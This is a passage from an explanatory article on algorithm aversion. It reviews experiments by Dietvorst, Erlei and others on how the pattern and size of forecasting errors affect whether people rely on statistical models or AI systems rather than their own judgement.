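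Even with both features, the result contradicts the idea that people just count exact hits, since people who did so would have chosen the model with two hits over the one with none. But the study provides little evidence about *rare* large errors, because the sometimes-perfect model was far off in eight trials out of ten.

### Two patterns with the same average error

Study 3d is a cleaner test, because it changed the pattern of errors while keeping the average error and the average bonus the same. Participants predicted the output of a "number machine" that turned three inputs, each between 0 and 10, into one output. The correct answer was

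0.35a + 0.15b + 0.5c, plus or minus 1,

rounded to a whole number. Whether the machine added or subtracted 1 was random, so no forecaster could know it in advance.

In each of 20 practice trials, participants saw the inputs, made their own prediction, and then saw a statistical model's prediction and the correct answer. For about half of the participants, the model used the formula but left out the 1 that the machine randomly added or subtracted, so it was off by 1 every time. For the others, the model also predicted whether the machine would add or subtract 1, which made it exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest of the time.

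Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for one paid trial. They would lose ten cents of a $1 bonus for each unit of error, so using either version of the model would earn them 90 cents on average. Of the people who had seen the model that was always off by 1, 36% (90 of 250) chose to use it, compared with 51% (129 of 251) of those who had seen the model that was off by 0 or 2. The difference is about 15 percentage points, give or take 9.

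Because the average errors are equal, any α below 1 favours the model that is off by 0 or 2, and any α above 1 favours the other. The four studies then compare as follows:

| Study | More popular model | Values of α that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Exact eight times in nine, off by 9 once | Below about 1.72 |
| 3b | Exact six times in nine, off by 3, 7 and 11 | Below about 1.45 |
| 3c | Always off by 1 | Above about 0.128 |
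| 3d | Off by 0 or 2, half the time each | Below 1 |

An α between about 0.13 and 1 fits the more popular model in all four studies, and that range includes the α of about 0.47 that matched the average petal ratings. Only Study 3d sets the upper limit of 1. The table doesn't give everyone's α, because people differ and no one took part in all four studies.

In Study 3d, more people used the model with the riskier payoff, so caution about money can't explain the result. Using the model that was always off by 1 effectively guaranteed 90 cents, while using the other gave an even chance of $1 or 80 cents. Dietvorst points out that people generally avoid risk with money but seem to seek it with prediction error. Here the first tendency favored the model that was always off by 1, and the second favored the other.

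Using either model was also a better decision than relying on one's own predictions. In the practice trials, participants' predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of 501 people did better than the model they saw. In the paid trial, participants' predictions were off by an average of 1.67 and the models' by 0.96, so choosing their own predictions cost participants about seven cents on average. Nearly two-thirds of the people offered the model that was always off by 1 still turned it down.

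More people chose to use the model when it was sometimes exact, but almost half of those offered that version still rejected it. If everyone who would use the model that is always off by 1 would also use the one that is sometimes exact, the figures imply that about 36% of people would use either model, 49% would use neither, and the remaining 15% would use only the one that is sometimes exact.

### Skill, luck and the number machine

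Study 3d has its own complication, because Dietvorst told participants that the machine always used the same process, without showing them the random step. They could easily have concluded that a good enough forecaster would be right every time. If so, a model that had just missed 20 times out of 20 would seem to have a systematic fault, while a model that was right half the time would seem to have learned most of the rule.

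Neither model was more skilful than the other. Both used the same formula, and the second model's exact predictions came from guessing a coin flip. Some participants may have preferred it because they mistook lucky guesses for skill, rather than because they found one miss of 2 less annoying than two misses of 1. Both explanations predict the same choice, but telling participants about the coin flip would help to separate them, since participants would then have no reason to think one model more skilful.

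Another limitation is that each participant compared one model with themselves, so confidence in their own predictions affected the choice. In Study S3e, participants instead chose between two models, and the result replicated. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on that confidence, although people choosing between two models could still mistake luck for skill.

Earlier research is consistent with this. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that people prefer forecasting methods whose performance varies more, all else being equal. Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, reports that participants in one of the experiments paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

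### When "right" does not mean close

The models in Study 3 predicted only numbers, so a prediction could be right only by matching the answer or coming close to it. Many real forecasts also imply a simple outcome, such as who will win an election, and people may care more about that than the number.

*The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic*, a poster by Naborn and Bogard (2024), describes a study in which 164 MTurk workers evaluated two pundits. One had predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1 point. Smith won by 3 points. Participants preferred the first pundit, who had named the winner but missed the margin by 6 points, to the second, who had missed it by 4.

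No value of α can explain this preference. Each pundit made only one forecast, and any penalty that grows with the size of the error is lower for the closer forecast, so people must have been judging something besides how close the forecasts were.

How much weight people give to a simple fact, such as which team is ahead, depends on the situation. In a second study, 443 people evaluated two fans' predictions about a match between the Wildcats and the Bulldogs. One fan predicted the Wildcats by 10 and the other the Bulldogs by 3, and the Wildcats were ahead by 2. Some participants read that the predictions were for the final score, and others that they were for halftime, when being ahead matters less. The preference for the fan who had picked the right team was weaker when the predictions were for halftime.

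Judging forecasters this way can make sense for someone who only wants to know who won, but it is a poor way to find a skilled forecaster. Naborn and Bogard ran a simulated tournament with professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the winner of the next game than forecasters who had come closer to the margin. Study 3d is an extreme case of this problem, because the exact predictions reflected no skill beyond what the other model already had.

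These studies concern human pundits and fans, and each participant judged hypothetical forecasts. If the same habit carries over to AI forecasts, the harm done by a moderate error will depend on whether it crosses a threshold that matters to the user, such as freezing. A forecast of 1 degree Celsius for a night that reaches −1 is off by 2 degrees, but a gardener who left seedlings outside will count it as wrong. A forecast of 20 degrees for a day that reaches 26 is off by three times as much but may pass as right, because both temperatures are warm. A model with frequent moderate errors could therefore seem reliable in July and useless in a frosty April, even if its average error is the same in both months.

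### Large misses that only one model makes

Dietvorst's experiments suggest that when the average error is the same and all the errors are small, more people will use a model that is sometimes exact than one that never is. Studies 3a to 3d don't include the comparisons needed to tell how far this extends to rare large errors.

Study 3a comes closest to the pattern, because the mostly exact model made one large miss in nine trials. But the compromise model missed by 8 in the same trial. Participants could see that both models were far off when the answer was 14, so they had little reason to blame either. Without that trial, the study is a choice between a perfect model and one that is always off by 1, which people can make without weighing different kinds of error. Study 3b has a milder version of the same problem, because the compromise model missed by 7 and 5 in the trials where the mostly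 exact model missed by 11 and 7.

In Study 3d, the two models had equal average errors, and only one made the larger misses. But those misses were only 2 units, twice the size of the other model's, and happened half the time. In the temperature example, the mostly exact forecaster's miss is ten times the size of the steady forecaster's.

A direct test would be easy to run with the same bonus rule. One model would be off by 1 in every trial, and the other would be exact in nine of every ten trials and off by 10 in the remaining one. Participants would earn an average of 90 cents per trial with either model, but they would earn nothing in the trial where the second model was wrong.

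If people have diminishing sensitivity to error, their preference for the model that is sometimes exact should grow stronger in this test as its misses become rarer and larger, with average error held constant. Suppose a model misses by k units once in every k trials and is otherwise exact. Its average error is always 1, but its average penalty is k^α/k, which falls as k rises if α is below 1. At the petal study's α of 0.47, the penalty is 1 for a model that is always off by 1, 0.69 for one that is off by 2 half the time, and 0.30 for one that is off by 10 once in ten trials.

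That may be true up to a point, but the formula leaves out what an error may lead people to suspect about the model. Someone who sees a model miss by 10 may wonder what else is wrong with it, especially if another forecaster got the same trial right. Study 3d can't show how large an error must be to raise such doubts, because an error of 2 on a scale of 0 to 10 gives people little reason to worry.

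The experiments also measured whether people would start using a model, not whether they would stop. Participants saw all the practice errors before any money was at stake and then made a single choice, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a model again after losing a bonus to a large miss. The most anyone could lose was $1.21, and Dietvorst warns that people's preferences about error may matter less when a forecast has larger consequences, such as making them late.

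## Why do people prefer human judgement when no forecast can be exact?

Many outcomes depend partly on chance, so even the best possible algorithm may make frequent moderate errors. A person who is less accurate on average may still seem more likely to get a forecast exactly right.

Dietvorst has helped develop two explanations for why people prefer human judgement in these cases. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing it make a mistake. In 2020, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti argued that people choose whichever method they think is most likely to give a near-perfect answer, and that this puts algorithms at a disadvantage when outcomes are hard to predict.

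### After people see an algorithm err

In Study 1 of the 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers. Participants read about real applicants to an MBA programme, including their test scores, work experience and interview ratings, and forecast how well each had gone on to do as a percentile, where 90 meant better than about 90% of classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

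One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true percentile after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants instead, a third made their own and also saw the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for ten paid forecasts.

Neither the model nor the participants forecast well. In the group that saw both records, the model missed by an average of 23.1 percentile points and the participants by 26.7. If the true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a forecaster who always said 50 would miss by 25 on average. The model was still the better choice, because participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with its forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

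People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Confidence followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

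Studies 3a and 3b used a more predictable task, ranking the 50 US states by their number of departing airline passengers. In Study 3b, which had 1,036 participants, the model missed by 4.4 places on average and people by 8.3, yet seeing the model's record made participants less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, participants who saw both the model's record and the human's were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them (610 of 741) had seen it do better. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, the effect remained clear in three of the four studies that could test it, but was too weak to be conclusive in Study 3a.

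The models in these studies made errors of many sizes, and the researchers did not compare one error pattern with another. The results show that an imperfect record puts people off an algorithm, but not whether the occasional large errors or the frequent smaller ones were responsible.

### Do people think humans can be perfect?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) recounts an older explanation, Einhorn's 1986 proposal that people expect algorithms to err but believe humans can be perfect. The 2015 experiments provide a test of this idea, because participants in Study 3b estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right and how many they would get right themselves.

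| Exact forecasts out of 50 | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither record | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both records | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People greatly overestimated how often their own forecasts and the model's would be exact, but they expected more exact forecasts from the model. Among those who expected the model's forecasts to be exact more often than their own, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its forecasts and 55% if they had. A belief that people can forecast perfectly can't explain that drop.

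The estimates also cast some doubt on the claim that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. Compared with people who had seen neither record, people who had seen both expected about half as many exact forecasts from the model and about half as many from themselves. The confidence ratings support the claim better, because seeing errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but lowered confidence in the human in only one.

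The admissions task gives Einhorn's idea a little more support. People who had skipped the practice expected the model to come within 5 percentile points 47% of the time and themselves 37% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 28% for the model and 33% for themselves, so some people in this less predictable task did come to think they had the better chance of a near-perfect forecast. But people who had seen both records also avoided the model, even though they still put it ahead, at 37% to 32%. All of these participants gave their estimates after choosing a forecaster, so some may have been justifying their choice.

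### Why uncertainty makes the best algorithm less popular

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, a 2020 paper by Dietvorst and Bharti, reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. The researchers varied how predictable the outcomes were. According to *A Cloudy Future*, the Association for Psychological Science's description of the research, an equation determined some outcomes and others were random.

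Participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm's chance of an exact forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, and participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. Chicago Booth reports that this happened even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. Their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be exact mattered more to their choice.

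If this is right, better technology won't solve the problem. The algorithm in these tasks was already as good as possible, and its remaining errors were random. Dietvorst and Bharti, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, conclude that persuading people to use algorithms in uncertain domains is "not a case of waiting until technology improves".

Uncertainty might also make an algorithm less popular simply because it reduces the benefit of using one. Suppose a person's own misjudgements produce a root mean squared error of 3. With no random error, the best algorithm is always exact, so using it removes an error of 3. If we add random error of 4, the algorithm's error becomes 4 and the person's becomes 5, because independent errors combine as √(3² + 4²). The person's skill hasn't changed, but using the algorithm now reduces the error by only 1. Someone who judges forecasters by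 the typical size of their errors would still choose the algorithm, but would lose less by choosing the person instead. The gap in mean squared error is 9 in both cases, so this reason doesn't apply to anyone who judges by that measure.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to see which forecaster is better. Of the 90 people in the 2015 admissions task who saw both records, 29 did not see the model beat them over 15 forecasts. In the more predictable airline task of Study 3a, this was true of only 7 of 99 people, even though they saw just ten forecasts.

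Dietvorst and Bharti ran experiments in which people chose between two models with the same average performance. Neither model was human, and neither had an average advantage that uncertainty could shrink or hide. People still preferred the model with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off. Dietvorst thinks human forecasters appeal to people in the same way. He told Chicago Booth that a human is "a little worse on average" but "could knock it out of the park".

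Dietvorst also suspects that people will be more forgiving of machine-learning systems than of fixed formulas, because a system that improves with time might seem more capable of a near-perfect forecast, even if its record so far is the same as the formula's. He has not tested this, and in a task where the algorithm is already the best possible, it could not improve as people expect.

### How a worse forecaster can win

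A bakery can order flour using either an algorithm's forecast of daily bread sales or its manager's. In winter, sales follow a fixed pattern, and the algorithm's forecast is exact every day. In summer, the weather pushes sales 2 loaves above or below the pattern, with equal probability. The algorithm keeps forecasting the pattern, so it is off by 2 loaves every day. Only a forecaster who can predict the weather could have a lower average error in the long run.

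The manager knows the pattern too, but tries to guess which way the weather will push sales. Over ten summer days, she guesses right on four, and her forecasts for those days are exact. On the other six days she is off by 4.

| Forecaster, ten summer days | Errors | Mean absolute error | Exact forecasts | Average penalty with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Ten 2s | 2.0 | 0 | 1.41 |
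| Manager | Four 0s, six 4s | 2.4 | 4 | 1.20 |

An owner whose penalty for an error is its square root would prefer the manager, even though her average error is larger and she did slightly worse than a coin would have. So would anyone with an α below about 0.74, which includes the 0.47 that matched the average ratings in Dietvorst's petal study. If she had been exactly right on only three days, her average error would be 2.8, 40% more than the algorithm's, but her penalty would still be very slightly lower than the algorithm's, at 1.40. In winter the same owner would be happy with the algorithm, because its penalty would be zero.

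The example depends on the weather having only two possible effects. Random error often looks more like a bell curve, with small errors more common than large ones. The centre of such a curve is the best forecast no matter how little people mind large errors, so a person can't beat that forecast in the long run.

In tasks like that, diminishing sensitivity leads someone to choose a human forecaster only if they also wrongly believe that the human will be near-perfect more often than the model. In the 2015 airline study, participants who had seen neither record expected to get a third of the states exactly right, while participants actually got 4% exactly right. But they were just as unrealistic about the model. The 2020 explanation works only if people overrate themselves more than they overrate the algorithm, and if that difference grows as outcomes become less predictable.

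### Targets that only the algorithm has to meet

People may also reject an algorithm because it falls short of a goal. In a study described by Chicago Booth, participants believed that an algorithm would outperform their own forecasts, but stuck with human forecasting after learning that it didn't usually meet their performance goal. Dietvorst argues that people use human judgement by default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it would outperform them. *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016) describes the same process in two steps, in which people start with their usual method and then decide whether to switch.

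Suppose a shop owner wants sales forecasts to be within 5 units on nine days out of ten. The algorithm is that accurate on seven days out of ten, and the owner on five. Anyone comparing the two would pick the algorithm, but an owner who asks only whether the algorithm meets the target will reject it and keep using their own, less accurate forecasts.

This could produce the main 2020 result without diminishing sensitivity, because any fixed target becomes harder to meet as outcomes become less predictable. It explains choices between two models less well, where neither is the default. If people hold both models to the same target, they will choose the one that meets it more often. For a strict target, that is usually the model with more near-perfect forecasts. The two explanations are then hard to tell apart, since a person who treats every error beyond a limit as equally bad has a form of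 diminishing sensitivity.

Some evidence suggests that people's targets are unrealistically high. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that judge whether someone will repay a loan, reoffend, suit a job or live healthily. Respondents thought about one in four of the algorithms' decisions were wrong. The error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their estimates.

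However, Rebitschek and colleagues asked other respondents most of the same questions about human experts, and found no consistent difference between the errors people would accept from experts and from machines. People seem to want better performance from either than they expect to get. If a performance target makes people favour humans, it is probably because they apply it only when considering a switch, not because they set a higher target for machines. The survey was about yes-or-no decisions, though, and respondents had not watched a system fail or had to choose one.

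An earlier result fits the idea of a fixed target less well. In Study 2 of the 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 5 percentile points of the truth and others for forecasts within 20. Fewer people accepted the model under the wider margin, even though that margin made the target much easier for the model to reach, but the difference between the two groups was on the edge of statistical significance. Participants with the wider margin were about as confident in the model as those under the other payment rules, but they were more confident in their own forecasts, at 3.20 out of 5 against 2.67. The easier target apparently made them think they could manage without help.

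### Do people blame algorithms more for the same mistake?

In the 2015 studies, the humans made larger errors than the model, so participants did not see the two make identical mistakes. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) kept the mistake the same and varied whether a human or an algorithm made it. It also varied which method was presented as normal.

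In their first study, 594 people read about a college that tested its method of screening applicants on the applications of 100 former students, 30 of whom had failed to graduate. The screener had to identify those 30 and missed 16. Some participants read that the screener was a human admissions officer, and others that it was an algorithm. The researchers independently varied whether they described officers or algorithms as the conventional method. They said that the college had used the conventional method for ten years, that 85% of the sector also used it, and that the system depended on it.

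Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Conventional method | Algorithm made the mistake | Human made the mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

People judged the algorithm more harshly than the human in both cases, but the difference was less than half as large when the algorithm was the conventional choice. Calling algorithms conventional narrowed the difference mostly by making people judge the human more harshly. The human's harshness score rose by 0.37, while the algorithm's fell by only 0.10.

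The description had a stronger influence on which method people recommended for the future. Across this study and a second one on loudspeaker quality control, which together had 1,199 participants, Tariq and colleagues found that when algorithms were the convention, people were even biased against humans who made mistakes.

These results support the 2015 claim that people judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same mistake, but they also suggest that part of the harshness is a reaction to unfamiliarity. Human judgement is the traditional way to choose students, so the model was the unfamiliar option in the admissions task. If algorithms become the usual choice in a field, people there may become less inclined to switch back to a human after an error. But ten years of use and wide adoption are also evidence that a method works, so participants may have sensibly inferred that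 the established method was better, as well as favouring it because it was familiar.

Harsher blame for algorithms' errors could also explain part of the 2020 result. The best algorithm makes more or larger errors in a less predictable task, so someone who judges each error severely has more reason to reject it, even without caring especially about exact forecasts. But harsher blame can't explain why people preferred the more variable of two models, since both were algorithms.

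### Giving up one's own forecast

In most of the 2015 studies, participants who chose the algorithm had to give up their own forecasts. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz argue in *Not So Averse After All* (2025) that this makes people look more averse to algorithms than they are. People become attached to a forecast they have worked on, and making it leaves them feeling that they know the subject. They also know their own reasons but not the algorithm's. All three would also be reasons to prefer their own forecast to another person's.

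Kotzian and his co-authors therefore gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. Participants used them to produce their own forecast for a senior manager. In two experiments of this kind, the researchers found very limited algorithm aversion. They conclude that the aversion in earlier research came largely from people's attachment to their own work.

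Study 4 of the 2015 paper provides evidence that attachment to one's own forecasts doesn't explain why people used the model less after seeing it make errors. Each of 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1, after seeing whatever that stranger had seen, so nobody had a forecast of their own to defend. Participants were more willing to choose the model than people in Study 1 had been, as Kotzian's argument would predict. Attachment may therefore lower algorithm use in general. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the stranger.

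The two experiments also differed in how participants could use the forecasts. Participants in Study 4 had to delegate all ten forecasts to one source, while Kotzian and colleagues let people combine two sources and keep control of the final number. When sources can be combined, a manager who doubts an algorithm can still move a little towards its forecast, which is not possible in an all-or-nothing choice.

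Kotzian and his co-authors tested several other explanations. Trust did not depend systematically on whether a forecast came from a human or an algorithm, and trust did not affect how much people used the forecast. Explaining how a forecast was made increased its use slightly, by a similar amount for both sources. Participants suspected that their superiors were sceptical of algorithms, but this did not affect what they did.

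The best-supported explanation was selective attention to performance. Participants tended to notice when a human source had the better record, but an algorithm had to be much further ahead before they saw it as better. This could help explain why so many people in the 2015 studies rejected a model that had just outperformed them. It explains the 2020 studies less well, because people there chose their own predictions even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. But Kotzian and his co-authors also found that participants acted on their beliefs about performance only when the source was human, so noticing that an algorithm is better may not be enough to make people use it.

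Attachment is similarly limited as an explanation for the 2020 results. It gives people a reason to prefer their own forecasts at every level of uncertainty, but no obvious reason to prefer them more as uncertainty rises. A version of Kotzian's experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how predictable the outcome is. If one source forecasts sales of 100 and the other 120, an answer of 110 limits the largest likely miss but gives up the chance of being exactly right if either source is. People who care most about near-perfect forecasts should therefore tend to pick one of the two numbers over a point between them, even when neither forecast is their own.

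## What happened when both error patterns were tested together?

None of the experiments so far compares frequent moderate errors with errors that are both rare and large. The crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closer. Its random errors are as large as 27 units and its faults as large as 30, and both appear in the same task with nearly the same average error.

### Two crops and a formula

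Erlei and colleagues recruited their 611 participants, all native English speakers in the United States and Britain, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each played a farmer and forecast the two crops' water needs in thousands of gallons. In every round they saw the hours of sunshine (1 to 18), the temperature (32 to 108 degrees Fahrenheit) and the wind speed (5 to 61 km/h). The correct answers were

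easy crop = 40 + 0.1 × sunshine + 0.9 × wind + random error

hard crop = 40 + 0.15 × sunshine + 0.55 × temperature − 0.3 × wind + random error.

With 10 hours of sunshine, 70 degrees and a wind of 30 km/h, the easy crop needs 68 and the hard crop 71, before any random error. Participants never saw the formulas. The instructions told them to ignore temperature and focus mainly on wind for the easy crop, but they had to find a rule for the hard crop themselves.

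The "AI system" was only the correct formula, sometimes with a fault added, so the results don't depend on how good AI models were in 2024. But people's expectations of anything called AI may have changed since then.

Participants first studied a table of 20 past rounds, which listed the inputs, the water each crop had needed, the AI's forecasts and the size of its errors. A graph showed the same errors. Participants then made ten unpaid practice forecasts for each crop, and after each one they saw their own forecast, the AI's and the correct answer. They could reopen the table and graph throughout practice, so they relied less on memory than the participants in Dietvorst's experiments.

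In each of the ten paid rounds that followed, participants forecast both crops and then chose, for each crop, whether to use their own forecast or the AI's. They could not see the AI's forecast before choosing and got no feedback afterwards, so only a large error seen during practice could put them off the AI.

At the end, the researchers drew one of the paid forecasts at random. It earned 35 coins minus one for each unit of error, at 14 coins to £1, so an exact forecast paid £2.50 and each unit of error cost about 7p. Because every unit cost the same, two patterns with the same average error pay the same on average.

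### The same average error, very different squares

Three of the six groups faced the frequent moderate random errors, between −5 and 5. The other three faced the rare large errors, with no error in 80% of rounds and an error between −27 and 27 in the rest.

The frequent and rare error patterns have nearly equal mean absolute errors, at 2.5 and 2.7, but different mean squared errors. For the frequent pattern, the mean squared error is 5²/3, or about 8.3. For the rare pattern, it is 27²/3, or 243, in the rounds with an error, and 0.2 × 243, or about 49, over all rounds.

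The AI's mean squared error is almost six times higher with rare large errors than with frequent moderate ones. But someone with an α of 0.47, the value that matched Dietvorst's petal ratings, would give the rare large errors an average penalty of 0.64, less than half the 1.45 for the frequent moderate errors.

But random error also affects the participants' own forecasts, which they had to compare with the AI's. It adds the same amount to both mean squared errors, so a person who judges by squared error would gain equally from delegating under either pattern. For a person with diminishing sensitivity, a little noise hardly changes the penalty for a forecast that is already 12 units off, but raises it a lot for one that would otherwise be exact. If Dietvorst is right, people should therefore delegate more for both crops under the rare large errors, when the AI is exact four times in five.

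The researchers combined the two kinds of random error with three versions of the AI: one with no fault, one with a fault on the hard crop and one with a fault on the easy crop.

| Random error | Fault in the AI | People | Easy crop delegated | Hard crop delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | None | 102 | 46% | 78% |
| Frequent, moderate | Hard crop: large, half the time | 103 | 35% | about 37% |
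| Frequent, moderate | Easy crop: large, half the time | 100 | about 28% | 73% |
| Rare, large | None | 101 | 52% | 71% |
| Rare, large | Hard crop: moderate, every time | 100 | 41% | about 32% |
| Rare, large | Easy crop: moderate, every time | 105 | about 20% | 82% |

The figures marked "about" combine the rates Erlei and colleagues report separately for participants who forecast better than the faulty AI and those who forecast worse.

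### Delegating to the best possible AI

When the AI had no fault, nearly everyone should have delegated both crops. On the easy crop, it beat 95% of participants under frequent errors and all of them under rare ones, and on the hard crop no participant beat it.

Participants delegated 52% of their easy forecasts under rare large errors and 46% under frequent moderate ones, a difference in the direction that diminishing sensitivity predicts. On the hard crop the order reversed, and they delegated 71% under rare errors and 78% under frequent ones. If the researchers drew a hard forecast for payment, keeping it instead of delegating cost the participant an average of about 80p under rare errors and 68p under frequent ones, so refusing the AI was more expensive in the group that refused more often.

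Neither difference was statistically significant in the basic analysis. The difference on the hard crop became significant when Erlei and colleagues controlled for participants' numeracy and attitudes to risk, but the estimate barely changed. In their regression, which allows for stable differences between people, the estimated effect of rare errors on delegation was −2.4 percentage points without these controls and −2.6 with them. The standard error was 1.3 both times, so a change of 0.2 points was enough to cross the usual significance threshold. A one-step difference on the risk-attitude scale was associated with a 3.2-point difference in delegation, which is larger than the estimated effect of the error pattern.

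The groups were too small to detect a modest effect, so the pattern could still matter despite the lack of a clear difference. Judging from the study's other comparisons, the margin of error is about 9 points either way for the 7-point gap on the hard crop and about 10 for the 6-point gap on the easy crop. The reversal between the crops is more interesting than either gap alone, but the researchers tested each crop separately and did not test the reversal. They had registered this part of the study as exploratory, with no prediction about which pattern people would prefer.

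In the practice rounds, the AI happened to miss by about one unit more under rare errors than under frequent ones. The gap almost vanished in the paid rounds, when nobody could see it. It is also less of a problem because participants' own forecasts were worse in the unlucky rounds too, which left the AI's practice lead over them almost the same under both patterns. That lead was 7.1 units for each pattern on the easy crop, and 9.7 and 10.1 on the hard one. A participant who compared the AI's record with their own would therefore have had about the same reason to delegate under either pattern. One who looked only at the AI's errors would have had less reason to delegate under rare errors on both crops, but people delegated less on only one.

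### Noise that makes people doubt themselves

Erlei and colleagues think the difference on the hard crop came from participants' confidence in themselves. Participants were less confident in their own hard-crop forecasts under constant noise (2.08 out of 5) than under rare errors (2.42), while their confidence in the AI did not differ significantly. The hint may have prevented these doubts on the easy crop, where participants already had a rule to follow.

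This would explain why people did not delegate more when the AI's forecasts were exact more often, although Dietvorst and Bharti's 2020 explanation would suggest that they should. The rare-error pattern made the AI exact more often, but it also made people more willing to rely on their own forecasts.

The extra confidence had little basis. The formula gives the hard crop an average need of 70. A person who ignored all three inputs and always answered 70 would miss by about 11 units on average under frequent errors and about 12 under rare ones. Participants missed by an average of 12.0 and 13.8 units, respectively, so both groups did worse than this strategy, and the more confident group did so by a wider margin.

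The evidence for this explanation is limited. Participants rated their confidence after the paid rounds, so some who had kept their own forecasts may have given ratings that justified that choice. The researchers also compared several perceptions, including estimates of accuracy and ratings of trust, and only confidence on the hard crop differed significantly between the two groups. They did not test whether the difference in confidence accounted for the difference in delegation.

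A later experiment supports one step of the argument, the link between self-confidence and delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. Participants repeatedly rated their confidence in themselves and the likelihood that the AI would be right. Among people with the same belief about the AI, ten extra points of self-confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the odds of delegating by about 14%. Ten extra points of belief in the AI raised the odds by about 21%. Self-confidence therefore seems to matter, though somewhat less than belief in the AI. The researchers measured confidence without manipulating it, so something else could have driven both the confidence and the choice to delegate.

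If the explanation is right, it applies only where the same randomness affects both forecasters. For example, a sudden storm that keeps customers at home can throw off both a shop manager's forecast and a sales model's. The explanation would not cover errors caused by a bug in the model, because they give the manager no new reason for self-doubt.

### Faults that only the AI has

In four of the groups, the AI had a fault on one crop. When the AI's random errors were frequent, the fault was large (24 units on the easy crop, 30 on the hard one) and occurred in half of the rounds. When they were rare, the fault was moderate (10 to 14 units on the easy crop, 13 to 17 on the hard one) and occurred in every round. In both cases, the fault averaged 12 units per round on the easy crop and 15 on the hard one.

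The researchers made the faults large enough that most people would forecast better than the faulty AI, and about three-quarters of participants did. Refusing to delegate was therefore usually the right choice, so these results concern how people respond to a bad model, not algorithm aversion.

On the hard crop, the large fault that occurred half the time and the moderate fault that occurred every time each cut delegation by about 40 percentage points. On the easy crop, the large fault cut delegation from 46% to about 28%, while the moderate fault cut it from 52% to about 20%. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people punish the frequent moderate fault more, but only on the task they know something about.

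The statistics are weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the regression, the frequent fault reduced delegation by an extra 6.6 points on the easy crop, with a standard error of 3.2, which is barely significant. On the hard crop the extra reduction was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 4.9. The second estimate could easily be due to chance, but the two estimates are too close for the study to show that people treat the crops differently.

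The result on the easy crop also has a simpler explanation. During practice, the AI with the frequent fault missed by an average of 15.28 units, and the AI with the larger, less frequent fault missed by 13.68. The participants who saw the frequent fault also happened to forecast slightly better than the other group, so they had more reason to keep their own forecasts even if they cared only about average error. In the table below, the AI's lead is the participants' average error during practice minus the AI's, so a negative number means that the participants did better.

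| Crop and fault | AI's lead without the fault | AI's lead with the fault | Delegation without the fault | Delegation with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: large, half the time | 7.1 | −3.2 | 46% | about 28% |
| Easy: moderate, every time | 7.1 | −5.6 | 52% | about 20% |
| Hard: large, half the time | 9.7 | −4.1 | 78% | about 37% |
| Hard: moderate, every time | 10.1 | −3.2 | 71% | about 32% |

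On the easy crop, the frequent fault moved the comparison 12.6 units in the participants' favour, and the less frequent one moved it 10.2. On the hard crop, the shifts were almost equal, at 13.3 and 13.9, and the drops in delegation were almost equal too. Across all four cases, larger shifts came with larger drops in delegation. Four cases are too few to prove that participants were only comparing averages, but comparing averages could explain most of the differences in delegation without any effect from the pattern of error.

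Another problem is that each fault was paired with a different kind of random error. People who saw the moderate fault in every round also saw rare random errors of up to 27 units, so their AI was nearly always wrong and occasionally very far off. People who saw the large fault also saw small random errors in every round, so their AI was within 5 units half the time and off by roughly 20 to 30 otherwise. Neither group saw either pattern on its own. An experimenter would need to hold the random error constant to separate its effects from those of the fault.

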